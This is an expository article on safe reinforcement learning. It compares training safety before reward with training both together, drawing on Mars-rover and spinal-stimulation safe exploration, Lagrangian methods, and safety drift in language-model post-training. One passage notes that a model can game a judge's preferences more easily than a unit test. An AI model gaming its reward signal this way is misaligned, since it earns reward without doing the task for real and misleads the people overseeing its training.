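# Learning Safety Before Reward, or Both at Once

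## Two orders for the same problem

Safe reinforcement learning studies how to train systems to earn reward without breaking safety limits. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number (the reward) for how well they served the task, and shifts its behavior toward whatever earns more. With safety limits, developers must also decide whether to train for safety and reward in separate phases or for both in every update. People who train robots and language models both face this decision, though "safety first" means something different in the two fields.

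Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, simulated a planetary rover on a 40-by-30 grid cut from real Martian elevation data. At each time step the rover could stay put or move one cell up, down, left or right. Cells with slopes steeper than 25 degrees counted as unsafe. The cells also differed in scientific value, and the rover started without a map of the slopes or the values. A rover trained only for safety could meet that goal perfectly by never moving. If the rover surveys the slopes first, it will spend much of its time on ground of no scientific interest, but if it looks for valuable cells first, it may tip over on the way.

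What should it learn first?

### The constrained problem

A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that picks an action in each state; for the rover, a state is a grid cell. The reward function $r$ gives the value of being in a state. The safety function $g$ gives each state a safety score, and the threshold $h$ is the lowest score that counts as safe. The rover's problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(s_t)\ge h\ \text{ for every } t.$$

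Here $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 (0.9 in the Mars simulation) that makes early reward count for more than late reward. Steeper ground has a lower $g$, and the threshold is the value of $g$ for a 25-degree slope.

A problem of this form is a constrained Markov decision process, in which an agent makes a sequence of decisions to maximize a reward while keeping one or more other quantities within limits. Most of the literature writes the limits as costs, each with a budget that the policy's expected total cost must not exceed. A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward for every unsafe act, but a large enough reward would then outweigh the penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps reward and cost separate for this reason, warning that penalties can encourage safe behavior but rarely guarantee it.

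Limits also differ in strictness. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) describe seven common versions in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A limit on the average is much looser than a limit at every step. Suppose each step on unsafe ground counts as one violation, and the limit is an average of 0.1 violations per trip. A policy that crosses ten unsafe cells on one trip in a hundred, and none on the other ninety-nine, meets this limit. It would fail if the limit had to hold at every step, as it does for the rover. The language-model versions of the problem discussed below limit an average.

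### How a language model gets its training

A language model is a policy too. The state is the prompt $x$, the action is the response $y$, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces that response. The reward might be a score for helpfulness, and the safety function a score that drops when a response is toxic or helps with a crime.

Developers build these models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but no settled habit of answering questions or declining to. Everything after that is called post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. For the 32-billion-parameter model, pretraining and its extensions took about 47 days and post-training took about nine.

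Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written examples of good responses. These examples can include refusals of harmful requests.

Preference training comes next. People, or another model, look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. In the standard method, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it, developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a score $r(x,y)$. They fit it so that the gap between two scores predicts which response people preferred:

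$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the winner, $y_l$ the loser, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model toward high-scoring responses. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The push comes with a brake. What the training maximizes is

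$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model's response probabilities have moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model's scores are accurate only for the kind of response it was trained on, and without a penalty the model may end up producing only a handful of high-scoring answers.

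Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. The trick is that the penalized problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Run backwards, the formula recovers a reward from any model and its reference, namely $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term cancels when two responses to the same prompt go head to head. Putting the recovered reward into the preference formula leaves a loss that developers can compute directly from pairs of responses:

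$$-\log\sigma(s_w-s_l),$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the values of $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the winner and the loser. An update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. The loss contains no term for what the preference was about. Pairs in which the more helpful response wins make a model more helpful, and pairs in which the safer response wins make it safer. This makes DPO convenient for experiments on order, since the same method can run on either dataset first.

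The remaining stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, such as math problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. In the setup of *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), a correct response earns 1 and any other response earns 0, minus the same penalty for moving away from a reference model. The reward does not depend on whether the response is harmful. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers of models built around this kind of reasoning often skip preference training entirely, in which case the model has to get its safety training somewhere else.

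### Four schedules

Those parts fit together in four main ways.

1. Safety, then reward. The rover surveys slopes until it has established a safe region and then looks for science inside it. A language-model developer teaches refusals during supervised fine-tuning and then runs reinforcement learning on math and code.
2. Reward, then safety. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, train a model for helpfulness, make the result the new reference model, and train it again for harmlessness. Their method can also run in the opposite direction.
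3. Alternating. Xu, Lang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, estimate every cost before each update. If all the costs are within their limits, give or take a small tolerance, the policy takes one step toward more reward. If some cost is over its limit, the policy takes one step to bring that cost down.
4. Fully joint. Safe RLHF, a method by Dai and colleagues, fits one model to score helpfulness and another to score harmlessness, then trains the language model on both scores together, using a Lagrange multiplier (an adjustable weight on the safety limit) to balance them.

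The first two are staged training and the last is joint training. The alternating schedule is harder to classify. Each step optimizes a single objective, as in staged training, but a check on the safety limits determines which one, so neither is ignored for long. The schedule's effects are closer to those of joint training.

Language-model pipelines rarely match one schedule exactly. The Olmo 3 data table reproduced in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists safety examples in more than one stage. The CoCoNot dataset, for instance, contributes 10,957 examples to supervised fine-tuning and another 2,203 to DPO. Safety and reward therefore share both stages, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks follows. Other developers put the checkable tasks early and the preferences last. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes reasoning training first and a short RLHF phase for chat behavior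 at the end. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) run eight stages in series at Amazon and also finish with RLHF. They put it last because a model can game a judge's preferences more easily than a unit test, and this order gives it the least time to do so. Neither final stage is purely for safety, but wherever the preference data contains the safety examples, this order amounts to reward first.

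A published list of stages may also leave out some going back and forth. Developers typically switch between training techniques and tests until the model meets its specification, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

### What the first stage hands on

In its first stage, Wachi and Sui's rover identifies a set of cells that are safe with high probability and that it can both reach and return from. In the second stage, it chooses its next cell only from this set, even if the most scientifically valuable cell lies just outside. Safety is an enforced constraint here because the limit still restricts the rover while it optimizes reward. The simulated rover took no unsafe actions in either stage. The safety guarantee depends on assumptions, mainly that the rover starts on ground already known to be safe and that slopes vary smoothly enough for a reading in one cell to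 help predict its neighbors.

A language model that has learned to refuse harmful requests has no such set. Its refusals depend on its weights, which the next stage changes. The reward stage starts from safe behavior but can change it, which makes this inherited safety. Chang and colleagues write that the order of their own pipeline "does not protect earlier gains, because every later stage updates the same parameters". They were writing about capabilities, and in a small example from their results, the model's score on Seal-0, a search benchmark, fell from 54.0 right after search training to 51.4 one stage later, in the finished model.

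Safety can decline in the same way. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models harmful requests at each stage of their training and had another model judge the answers.

| Olmo 3 Instruct, share of answers judged unsafe | AILuminate requests | SORRY-Bench requests |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 35.4% | 39.0% |
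| After supervised fine-tuning | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| After DPO and reinforcement learning | 9.8% | 3.9% |

After supervised fine-tuning, the share of unsafe responses doubled on AILuminate but barely changed on SORRY-Bench. DPO raised it, even though the DPO data included safety examples, and on SORRY-Bench the reinforcement learning that followed partly reversed the increase. This is decent evidence that inherited safety can shift in a real pipeline, but weaker evidence about the cause. The stages differ in both data and objectives, as Latif and colleagues point out, so we can't attribute the rise specifically to the pursuit of reward.

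Reward can outweigh the reference-model penalty, so the penalty is not a hard limit on unsafe behavior. Suppose the reference model refuses a certain harmful request 99 times in 100, and the reward model scores compliance one point above refusal. By the exact solution above, the new model complies 2.7% of the time with a penalty weight of $\beta=1$ and 99.6% of the time with $\beta=0.1$.

The penalty also misses some changes. Training computes it on the current stage's prompts, so a stage made up of math problems doesn't directly penalize changes in how the model answers a request for help with a crime. The reference model also usually changes from stage to stage. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which reruns the post-training of Olmo's predecessor, OLMo 2, each reinforcement learning stage measures the model's distance from a frozen copy of that stage's starting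 model. Several modest departures can then add up to a large one without any stage incurring a large penalty.

Evidence from one field therefore doesn't carry over easily to the other. A proof that the rover stays safe while it seeks reward doesn't show that a fine-tuned language model will stay safe, and the slippage in Olmo 3 isn't a reason not to certify a safe region for a rover. Joint training falls between the two cases. The safety limit applies throughout reward optimization, but methods like Safe RLHF only push the average response to meet it, so individual responses can still break it.

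### What to measure

Comparing the orders comes down to samples needed, lost reward and constraint drift.

The samples needed are the trials, labels or generated responses that training uses to reach a given level of reward and safety. Staging can waste samples, since a rover that completes a full survey first will measure slopes it never needs to cross. It can also save effort later, because once the safe region is fixed, the search for reward no longer has to account for uncertainty about safety.

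Lost reward is the gap between the best reward possible under the true constraint and the reward a method reaches. Researchers can measure it directly in a simulation. Wachi and Sui set the score of a rover with full knowledge of both maps at 1.00, and the best version of their staged method reached 0.81, a loss of 0.19. Nobody knows the best possible score for a language model, so researchers instead compare a model's capabilities with and without safety training and call the loss a safety tax.

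Constraint drift is the loss of earlier safety as reward optimization changes the policy. Detecting it requires measuring safety between training stages, which many evaluations of finished models don't do. On AILuminate, the share of unsafe responses from Olmo 3 Instruct fell from 35.4% in the first model to 4.8% in an intermediate one, then rose to 9.8% in the last. Testing only the first and last models would miss this rise.

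## Certifying a safe region before seeking reward

A rover must use the slopes it has already measured to work out which neighboring cells are safe to enter, since it can't test for steep ground by driving onto it. The methods for doing this come from a simpler problem, in which actions don't change the system's state. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) describes physicians choosing among patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries. Some patterns help, but others cause pain, and the physicians must avoid trying a painful one even once. Each trial gives one noisy reading for one pattern.

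SafeOpt, the algorithm in that paper, certifies each pattern as safe before anyone tries it. Its successors do the same, but they differ in how much of the safe region they certify before seeking reward.

### Learning safety without unsafe trials

Someone has to supply a seed, meaning at least one decision already known to be safe, such as a well-studied therapy. Without a seed, the first trial could be unsafe.

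To get beyond the seed, the algorithm needs a model that predicts safety where it has no readings. It uses a Gaussian process, which turns a few noisy readings into a prediction for every possible decision $x$, with a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. The standard deviation is small near past readings and large far from them. A function called the kernel sets how much a reading at one point reveals about another. From the prediction the algorithm forms a confidence interval,

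$$\big[\mu(x)-\beta\,\sigma(x),\ \ \mu(x)+\beta\,\sigma(x)\big],$$

whose ends are the lower bound $\ell(x)$ and the upper bound $u(x)$. A larger $\beta$ gives wider, more cautious intervals. After every trial the algorithm intersects the new interval with the old ones, so the bounds only ever tighten.

It also needs a Lipschitz constant $L$, a limit on how fast safety can change between one decision and another. If safety at $x$ is at least $\ell(x)$, then at a distance $d$ from $x$ it is at least $\ell(x)-L\,d$. A new decision $x'$ joins the safe region when, for some $x$ already in the region,

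$$\ell(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ \ge\ h,$$

where $h$ is the safety threshold.

Suppose a stimulator has a dial with settings 1 to 10, the safety threshold is 0, and safety changes by at most 0.2 per notch. Setting 3 is the seed, and after a few readings its interval runs from 0.5 to 0.9. The lower bound of 0.5 certifies everything within 2.5 notches, which covers settings 1 through 5. If the true value is close to 0.9, more readings at setting 3 could extend this range to almost 4.5 notches and certify settings 6 and 7. Setting 3 is therefore an expander, meaning a certified decision whose upper bound is high enough that it might certify something new. Once its interval has narrowed to between 0.68 and 0.72, setting 3 certifies setting 6 but cannot certify setting 7, so the algorithm has to take its readings further along the dial.

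The region grows outward from the seed in steps like these. It can't cross a wide gap of unsafe settings, so the goal is the best decision reachable from the seed, which may be worse than the best safe decision overall.

### StageOpt and SafeOpt

In the original SafeOpt, one function measures both reward and safety, and a decision is safe if its reward stays above the threshold. At every trial, the algorithm tries the most uncertain decision among the expanders and the potential maximizers, which are certified decisions whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound. One trial may therefore probe the edge of the safe region and the next the most promising spot inside it.

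*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) presents StageOpt, an algorithm that certifies a safe region before seeking reward. It handles a reward function $f$ and one or more separate safety functions $g_i$.

1. Compute confidence intervals for every function from the readings so far.
2. Update the safe region. A decision needs a certificate from every safety function to get in.
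3. Find the expanders and try the one with the widest safety interval.
4. Repeat until every expander's interval is narrower than a tolerance $\varepsilon$, or until the trials set aside for expansion run out.
5. Switch to reward. At each remaining trial, pick the certified decision with the highest upper bound on $f$, so that uncertain decisions get the benefit of the doubt.

The main argument for separating the stages is that StageOpt avoids comparing uncertainty about safety with uncertainty about reward. An interleaved method has to make that comparison, which means little when the two have different units, such as a temperature and a gripping force. Staging also suits cases where safety and reward come from different measurements. In a clinical trial, for example, physicians could spend the whole expansion stage asking only whether the stimulation is comfortable.

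StageOpt comes with a theorem for each stage. Both set the width of the intervals by

$$\beta_t=B+\rho\sqrt{2\,\big(\Gamma_{t-1}+1+\log(1/\delta)\big)}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the failure probability the user will accept, $\rho$ is the noise level, and $\Gamma_t$ is the most information $t$ readings could give about the function. $B$ is an upper limit on the function's norm, which is defined by the kernel and measures how sharply the function bends.

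The expansion theorem assumes a truly safe seed, a correct $B$ and a correct Lipschitz constant. Let $t^*$ be the smallest whole number for which

$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}^2\,\Gamma_{nt^*}}\ \ge\ \frac{C\,\big(|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1\big)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of safety functions, $|\bar R_0(S_0)|$ counts the decisions that perfect readings could certify from the seed $S_0$, and $C$ depends only on the noise. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every trial is safe, and after $t^*$ trials the region contains everything that readings accurate to within $\varepsilon$ could certify.

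The reward theorem starts from that region. Let $Y$ be the smallest whole number for which

$$\frac{4\sqrt2}{\sqrt Y}\Big(B\sqrt{\Gamma_Y}+\rho\sqrt{2\,\Gamma_Y\,(\Gamma_Y+1+\log(1/\delta))}\Big)\ \le\ \zeta.$$

After $Y$ more trials, with probability at least $1-\delta$, StageOpt has found a decision whose reward is within $\zeta$ of the best in the region.

The expansion bound grows with the number of reachable decisions, whether or not any of them are worth reaching, and doubling the required accuracy roughly quadruples it. It looks almost identical to the bound for SafeOpt in the 2015 paper, where a single inequality of the same form covers expansion and optimization together. The theorems therefore establish that staging works, but they give no reason to expect it to be faster.

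Sui and colleagues tested StageOpt and SafeOpt in simulation. They drew random reward and safety functions on a 25-by-25 grid of decisions, with 30 combinations of functions and 10 random seeds for each, and ran both algorithms for 100 iterations. StageOpt switched to seeking reward once the safe region had not grown for 10 iterations, or at iteration 80 at the latest. They ran tests with one safety function, with three safety functions, and with comparisons between consecutive trials instead of numerical rewards. StageOpt expanded the safe region at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good decisions sooner.

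The advantage of staging is modest. With one safety function and ordinary numerical feedback, the two algorithms reportedly perform similarly. The experiments also used safety functions with a tenth of the reward function's amplitude, the kind of mismatch in scale that staging should handle better. An interleaved method with rescaled functions might have done as well.

In the clinical experiment, a tetraplegic patient completed 564 trials over 10 weeks, gripping with one hand while a 32-channel electrode array stimulated the spinal cord. StageOpt chose the electrode patterns and never tried an unsafe one, and the researchers exhaustively searched a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes. The physicians were confident that the algorithm had found the whole safe region somewhere between iterations 300 and 400. After about 400 iterations, the fitted curve of results rose clearly above the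 physicians' best choice.

This shows that a staged method can work on a person, but not whether it is better to learn safety before reward or both at once, because the study compared the method with physicians rather than with SafeOpt or any other interleaved method. The study also had only one patient, and its analysis assumes that the patient's response to stimulation stayed the same for ten weeks. If the response improved with practice, the later patterns would have looked better than they were.

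### When actions lead somewhere

A physician can choose any certified pattern next, but a rover can only drive to a neighboring cell, so a level cell may be useless or dangerous if steep ground surrounds it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) therefore added the two conditions that Wachi and Sui later applied to their rover, which are that it can reach a cell safely and return from it safely. Without the second condition, the rover could make a permitted move into a cell from which every exit is too steep.

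SNO-MDP, the rover's algorithm, keeps two maps. The pessimistic map holds the cells that are safe with high probability and meet both travel conditions, and the rover drives only on these cells. The optimistic map holds every cell that could still turn out to be safe.

In the safety step, the rover picks the expander with the most uncertain slope, takes the shortest certified route to it, and updates its estimates of both slope and reward on the way. When the expanders' intervals are narrow enough, it stops expanding and fixes the region. In the reward step, it plans a route inside that region, valuing each cell at the upper end of its reward interval.

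The guarantee resembles StageOpt's, with travel added. The bound on the safety step gains a factor for the map's diameter, the number of steps between the two cells that are hardest to travel between. With high probability the rover stays safe throughout, and

$$V^{\pi_t}(s_t)\ \ge\ V^*(s_t)-\epsilon_V\quad\text{for all but } t^* \text{ time steps}.$$

$V^{\pi_t}$ is the expected discounted reward from the rover's current position, $V^*$ is the most that any policy could achieve in expectation within the reachable safe region, and $\epsilon_V$ is an error that shrinks as the rover learns more about rewards. The exception for $t^*$ steps covers the survey, so a rover could satisfy the theorem and still spend most of its working life measuring slopes.

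### Stopping the survey early

Wachi and Sui use a stopping test called ES², for early stopping of exploration of safety. After each measurement, the rover makes a plan under assumptions that favor leaving the certified region. It assumes that uncertified cells are safe and have the highest reward consistent with the evidence, and that certified cells have the lowest. If the best plan under these assumptions still stays inside the certified region, surveying further has no benefit, and the rover starts seeking reward.

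For example, the rover could be on a line of four cells, A to D. It has certified A, B and C as safe, but D may or may not be safe. The rover can stay put or move one cell, and it collects the reward of the cell it ends up in. The discount factor is 0.9. The rover's low estimates of reward are 0.2 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.3 for C, and its high estimate for D is 0.9.

Staying in B forever is worth $0.6/(1-0.9)=6$. Moving from C to D and staying there would be worth $0.9/(1-0.9)=9$. The best plan from C leaves the certified region, so the survey continues.

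Now suppose new readings bring the high estimate for D down to 0.5. From C, heading back to B is worth 6. If the rover visits D first, the best it can do is collect 0.5, return to C and then settle in B, for a total of about 5.6. The best move from every certified cell now avoids D, so the survey ends, even though the rover still doesn't know whether D is safe.

A reward reading ended the safety step. Under ES², the rover still certifies ground before driving on it, but its reward estimates now help determine how long the safety step lasts, so training is no longer purely staged.

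The near-optimality guarantee still holds when the rover stops early, but it is usually looser. Its error term depends on how much information the rover has about rewards when it stops, and a rover that stops sooner has less.

A more aggressive version, P-ES², discounts each uncertified cell by the chance that it is unsafe. Suppose the high estimate for D is again 0.9 and D has a 50% chance of being safe. If the other cells are treated as certainly safe, a trip from C into D is now worth about 3, and the survey ends at once. If D is in fact safe and worth 0.9, the rover gets 6 when 9 was available. P-ES² therefore has no guarantee of near-optimal reward. Neither version affects the safety certificate.

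Wachi and Sui first tested these methods on a 20-by-20 grid with random rewards and safety values. SNO-MDP reached the best possible reward after switching to the reward step, and P-ES² reached it faster than ES². An older interleaved method, SafeExpOpt-MDP, sometimes got stuck in an area with mediocre rewards because it hadn't expanded the safe region far enough. On the Mars terrain, the score covers the whole run, so time spent surveying lowers a method's score.

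| Method on Mars terrain | What it does | Reward (full knowledge = 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explores safety and ignores reward | 0.34 |
| SNO-MDP | Completes the safety survey, then seeks reward | 0.49 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | Interleaves the two | 0.59 |
| SNO-MDP with ES² | Stops the survey when it can't raise reward | 0.78 |
| SNO-MDP with P-ES² | Stops it when it probably won't | 0.81 |

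None of the methods took an unsafe action in either experiment. On Mars, the pure staged method performed worse than the interleaved one, and staging did better only once the survey accounted for reward. The result comes from one patch of terrain, with a randomly generated reward map and a single number per method, so the exact gaps don't mean much. But the difference between 0.49 and 0.78 is large for a change to only the stopping rule.

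### Certifying only what the reward search needs

ES² adds a rule for stopping exploration but doesn't direct it, so the rover still heads for the most uncertain expander. In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) criticize this behavior in both StageOpt and SafeOpt. In one of their examples, StageOpt keeps testing decisions along the edge of the safe region even though the best decision is already known to be safe.

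GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration) starts with a decision that might earn a high reward, then checks whether it is safe. An ordinary reward-seeking algorithm, which doesn't account for safety, proposes the decision from the optimistic set. If the decision is already certified as safe, GoOSE allows it. If not, GoOSE takes safe readings chosen for what they reveal about that decision, working along a promising path toward it. Eventually GoOSE either certifies the decision or establishes that it can't do so to the required accuracy. If it can't, it rules the decision out and the reward-seeking algorithm proposes another.

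Every trial is safe with high probability under the usual assumptions. In the worst case, GoOSE explores as much as a full survey would, but only if the reward-seeker's proposals require it.

Turchetta and colleagues compared GoOSE with SafeOpt and StageOpt on random functions in one and two dimensions, and GoOSE converged on the best decision faster than either. The gap was wider in two dimensions, where the safe region has a longer boundary and more trials can be wasted along it. Reward and safety were the same function in these tests, so StageOpt did not benefit from its ability to handle reward and safety on different scales.

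They also simulated rovers looking for a safe path to a target, using 64 start-and-target pairs on 16 maps of Mars. To find its first path, GoOSE needed 30.0% as many samples as SafeMDP, and SafeExpOpt-MDP needed 38.4%. But SafeExpOpt-MDP, which aims to limit driving rather than samples, needed only 0.7% as much driving as SafeMDP, compared with 12.7% for GoOSE. GoOSE is guaranteed to find a path if one exists, within the limits of its accuracy, while SafeExpOpt-MDP is not.

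A full survey has another drawback when the outcome of each trial matters, as it does for patients. Expanding the safe region may mean testing many poor decisions because they lie on its edge. Losalka and Scarlett (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, warn that mapping the safe region before optimizing within it may give up a lot of reward. Their algorithm avoids this problem when risk rises steadily with one variable, as a drug's toxicity often does with its dose. Each setting of the other variables then has a single safety boundary, and the algorithm expands it only where a better outcome might lie beyond. They prove that the algorithm's average loss per trial falls toward zero.

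*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends goal-driven safe exploration from environments where each action has one known result to those where actions have random outcomes. It also applies the method to objects whose safety the robot doesn't know.

### The assumptions behind the certificate

StageOpt builds its safe region by the same rule as SafeOpt, and SNO-MDP and GoOSE build theirs from the same parts. An error in the certificate would therefore affect both staged and interleaved methods.

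In practice, researchers often replace the $\beta$ in the theorems with a constant, because the theoretical value tends to produce very wide intervals and slow exploration. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), which adapted SafeOpt for tuning drones, set it to 2 and also dropped the Lipschitz constant. Wachi and Sui used 2 in both of their experiments, and Turchetta and colleagues used 3. The theorems therefore don't cover the clean safety records in those simulations, which are encouraging results for particular settings.

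Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tested how the shortcut can affect safety. They generated 100 random functions whose norm was exactly 10 and ran each algorithm 10,000 times per function. They tried SafeOpt with $\beta=2$ and with a $\beta$ calculated from a valid formula, using a norm bound that was too low, correct or too high. For the calculated versions, they targeted a failure probability of at most 1%.

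| SafeOpt setting | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=2$ | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Norm bound 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Norm bound 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

The worst function matters more than the average here, because a user has only one function and doesn't know which kind it is. On the worst one, $\beta=2$ led to 2,862 unsafe runs out of 10,000. The correct setting produced no unsafe runs, but almost a third of runs could not start, which partly explains why people use a constant $\beta$.

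The norm bound is a more serious problem because an engineer may know how fast a motor's temperature can rise, but has no comparable way to know the norm of an unknown function. The certificate fails if the guess is too low, and exploration stalls if it is too high. The bound can't be tuned by trial and error, since the trials have to be safe from the start. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice while they rely on this bound. A wrong kernel can also make the trials unsafe, as happened in the 2024 experiments when a model assumed the function varied over distances four times too long.

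*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) is one of several responses. It removes the need for the norm bound by adjusting the intervals according to how often they have been wrong so far. In exchange, the user accepts a chosen rate of unsafe trials instead of aiming for none, which may be fine for a recommender system but is harder to justify for a spinal implant.

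Fiedler and colleagues' own proposal, LoSBO, takes the Gaussian process out of the safety certificate. It assumes only a Lipschitz constant $L$ and a maximum measurement error $E$. After a reading $y$ at $x$, a new decision $x'$ is safe if

$$y-E-L\,d(x,x')\ \ge\ h.$$

The true value at $x$ is at least $y-E$, and it can't fall by more than $L\,d(x,x')$ between $x$ and $x'$. If both assumptions hold, safety is certain rather than highly probable. LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose where to look next, but errors in that model can only waste trials. In the same tests, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, almost never failed to start, and reached 90.90% of the best performance.

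Safety now depends on knowing $L$. In the simulations, the researchers could calculate it from the function. A real user would have to get it from physics or a detailed simulation, which Fiedler and colleagues consider realistic for many control problems. But Turchetta and colleagues found the constant hard to estimate in practice and left it out of their experiments. LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of eventually finding the best reachable decision.

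Others have tried to learn the norm bound from data. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues first tried this in *PACSBO* (2024). In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), they generate many random functions that fit the readings so far and vary freely elsewhere. They compute each function's norm and use a value near the top of the range as the bound, which they never lower. To be 99% confident that the chance of underestimating the norm is at most 1%, they calculate that they need about 660 random functions. They tested the method on simulated robots and a real inverted pendulum, and report better safety and performance than SafeOpt.

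However, their safety theorem has to assume that the norm of the true function behaves like one more independent draw from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. If the true function is unlike the random ones, the bound can still be too low. This assumption about what unknown functions are usually like is easier to work with than the unknowable number it replaces, but a handful of safe readings can't confirm it.

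The disagreement has continued into 2026. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) builds a SafeOpt-style region from a different kind of uncertainty bound and proves safety for each iteration, whereas StageOpt's theorem covers all the trials at once. If trials were independent, a 1% risk in each would mean a 63% chance of at least one unsafe trial in a hundred. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* still allows a fixed $\beta$ as a practical relaxation and cites earlier work that found one sufficient. A review from September, *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), says that such heuristics often void the guarantees but may still produce usefully cautious behavior. That may be enough for a robot that can survive an occasional bump.

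Researchers have debated the seed, the starting point assumed to be safe, much less than the norm bound, although SafeOpt, StageOpt, SNO-MDP, LoSBO and the newer methods all depend on it. If the seed is unsafe, the first trial can cause harm before the algorithm has learned anything. A physician with a well-studied therapy or an engineer with a working controller can supply a good seed, but if a system has no trusted default, these methods have no safe region to expand from.

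## Optimizing reward and safety together

Joint training works even when nobody can supply a safe starting point, because a robot can begin with a random policy and learn from its violations of the safety limit. But it has to have accidents to learn what causes them. Accidents harm nobody in a simulator, where all the robot experiments below took place.

### Putting a price on violations

Write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's expected total reward, $J_C(\pi)$ for its expected total cost and $d$ for the limit on that cost. The task is to maximize $J(\pi)$ subject to $J_C(\pi)\le d$. The Lagrangian combines the two quantities in one expression:

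$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

To see why this helps, fix a policy and look for the $\lambda$ that makes $L$ smallest. If the policy is over the limit, the bracket is positive, and $L$ falls without end as $\lambda$ grows. If the policy is within the limit, the smallest value is $J(\pi)$, at $\lambda=0$. So

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda\ge0}\ L(\pi,\lambda)$$

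is the original problem in another form, because every unsafe policy scores minus infinity and every safe one scores its reward.

Algorithms solve this by swapping the maximum and minimum. For a fixed $\lambda$, finding the best policy is then ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r-\lambda c$, where $c$ is the cost of a single step. The swap doesn't change the answer if some policy keeps its total cost strictly below the limit, although this holds only approximately for neural networks.

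The primal-dual method searches for the policy (the primal variable) and the multiplier (the dual variable) at the same time, in a loop:

1. Update the policy to increase $J-\lambda J_C$.
2. Run the new policy and measure its cost.
3. Move the multiplier: $\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+K(J_C-d)\big)$, where $K$ is a step size.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the Lagrange multiplier as a learned penalty weight on constraint violations. The weight rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under.

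The penalty also tends to arrive late. Suppose a warehouse robot's policy is a single number, its speed. Each extra unit of speed earns 2 more points of reward per trip and causes 1 more bump, and the limit is 4 bumps per trip, so the best speed within the limit is 4. With both step sizes set to 1, each policy update adds $2-\lambda$ to the speed, where $\lambda$ is the multiplier, and each multiplier update adds the number of bumps minus 4 to $\lambda$.

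| Iteration | Speed (= bumps per trip) | Multiplier afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 0 |

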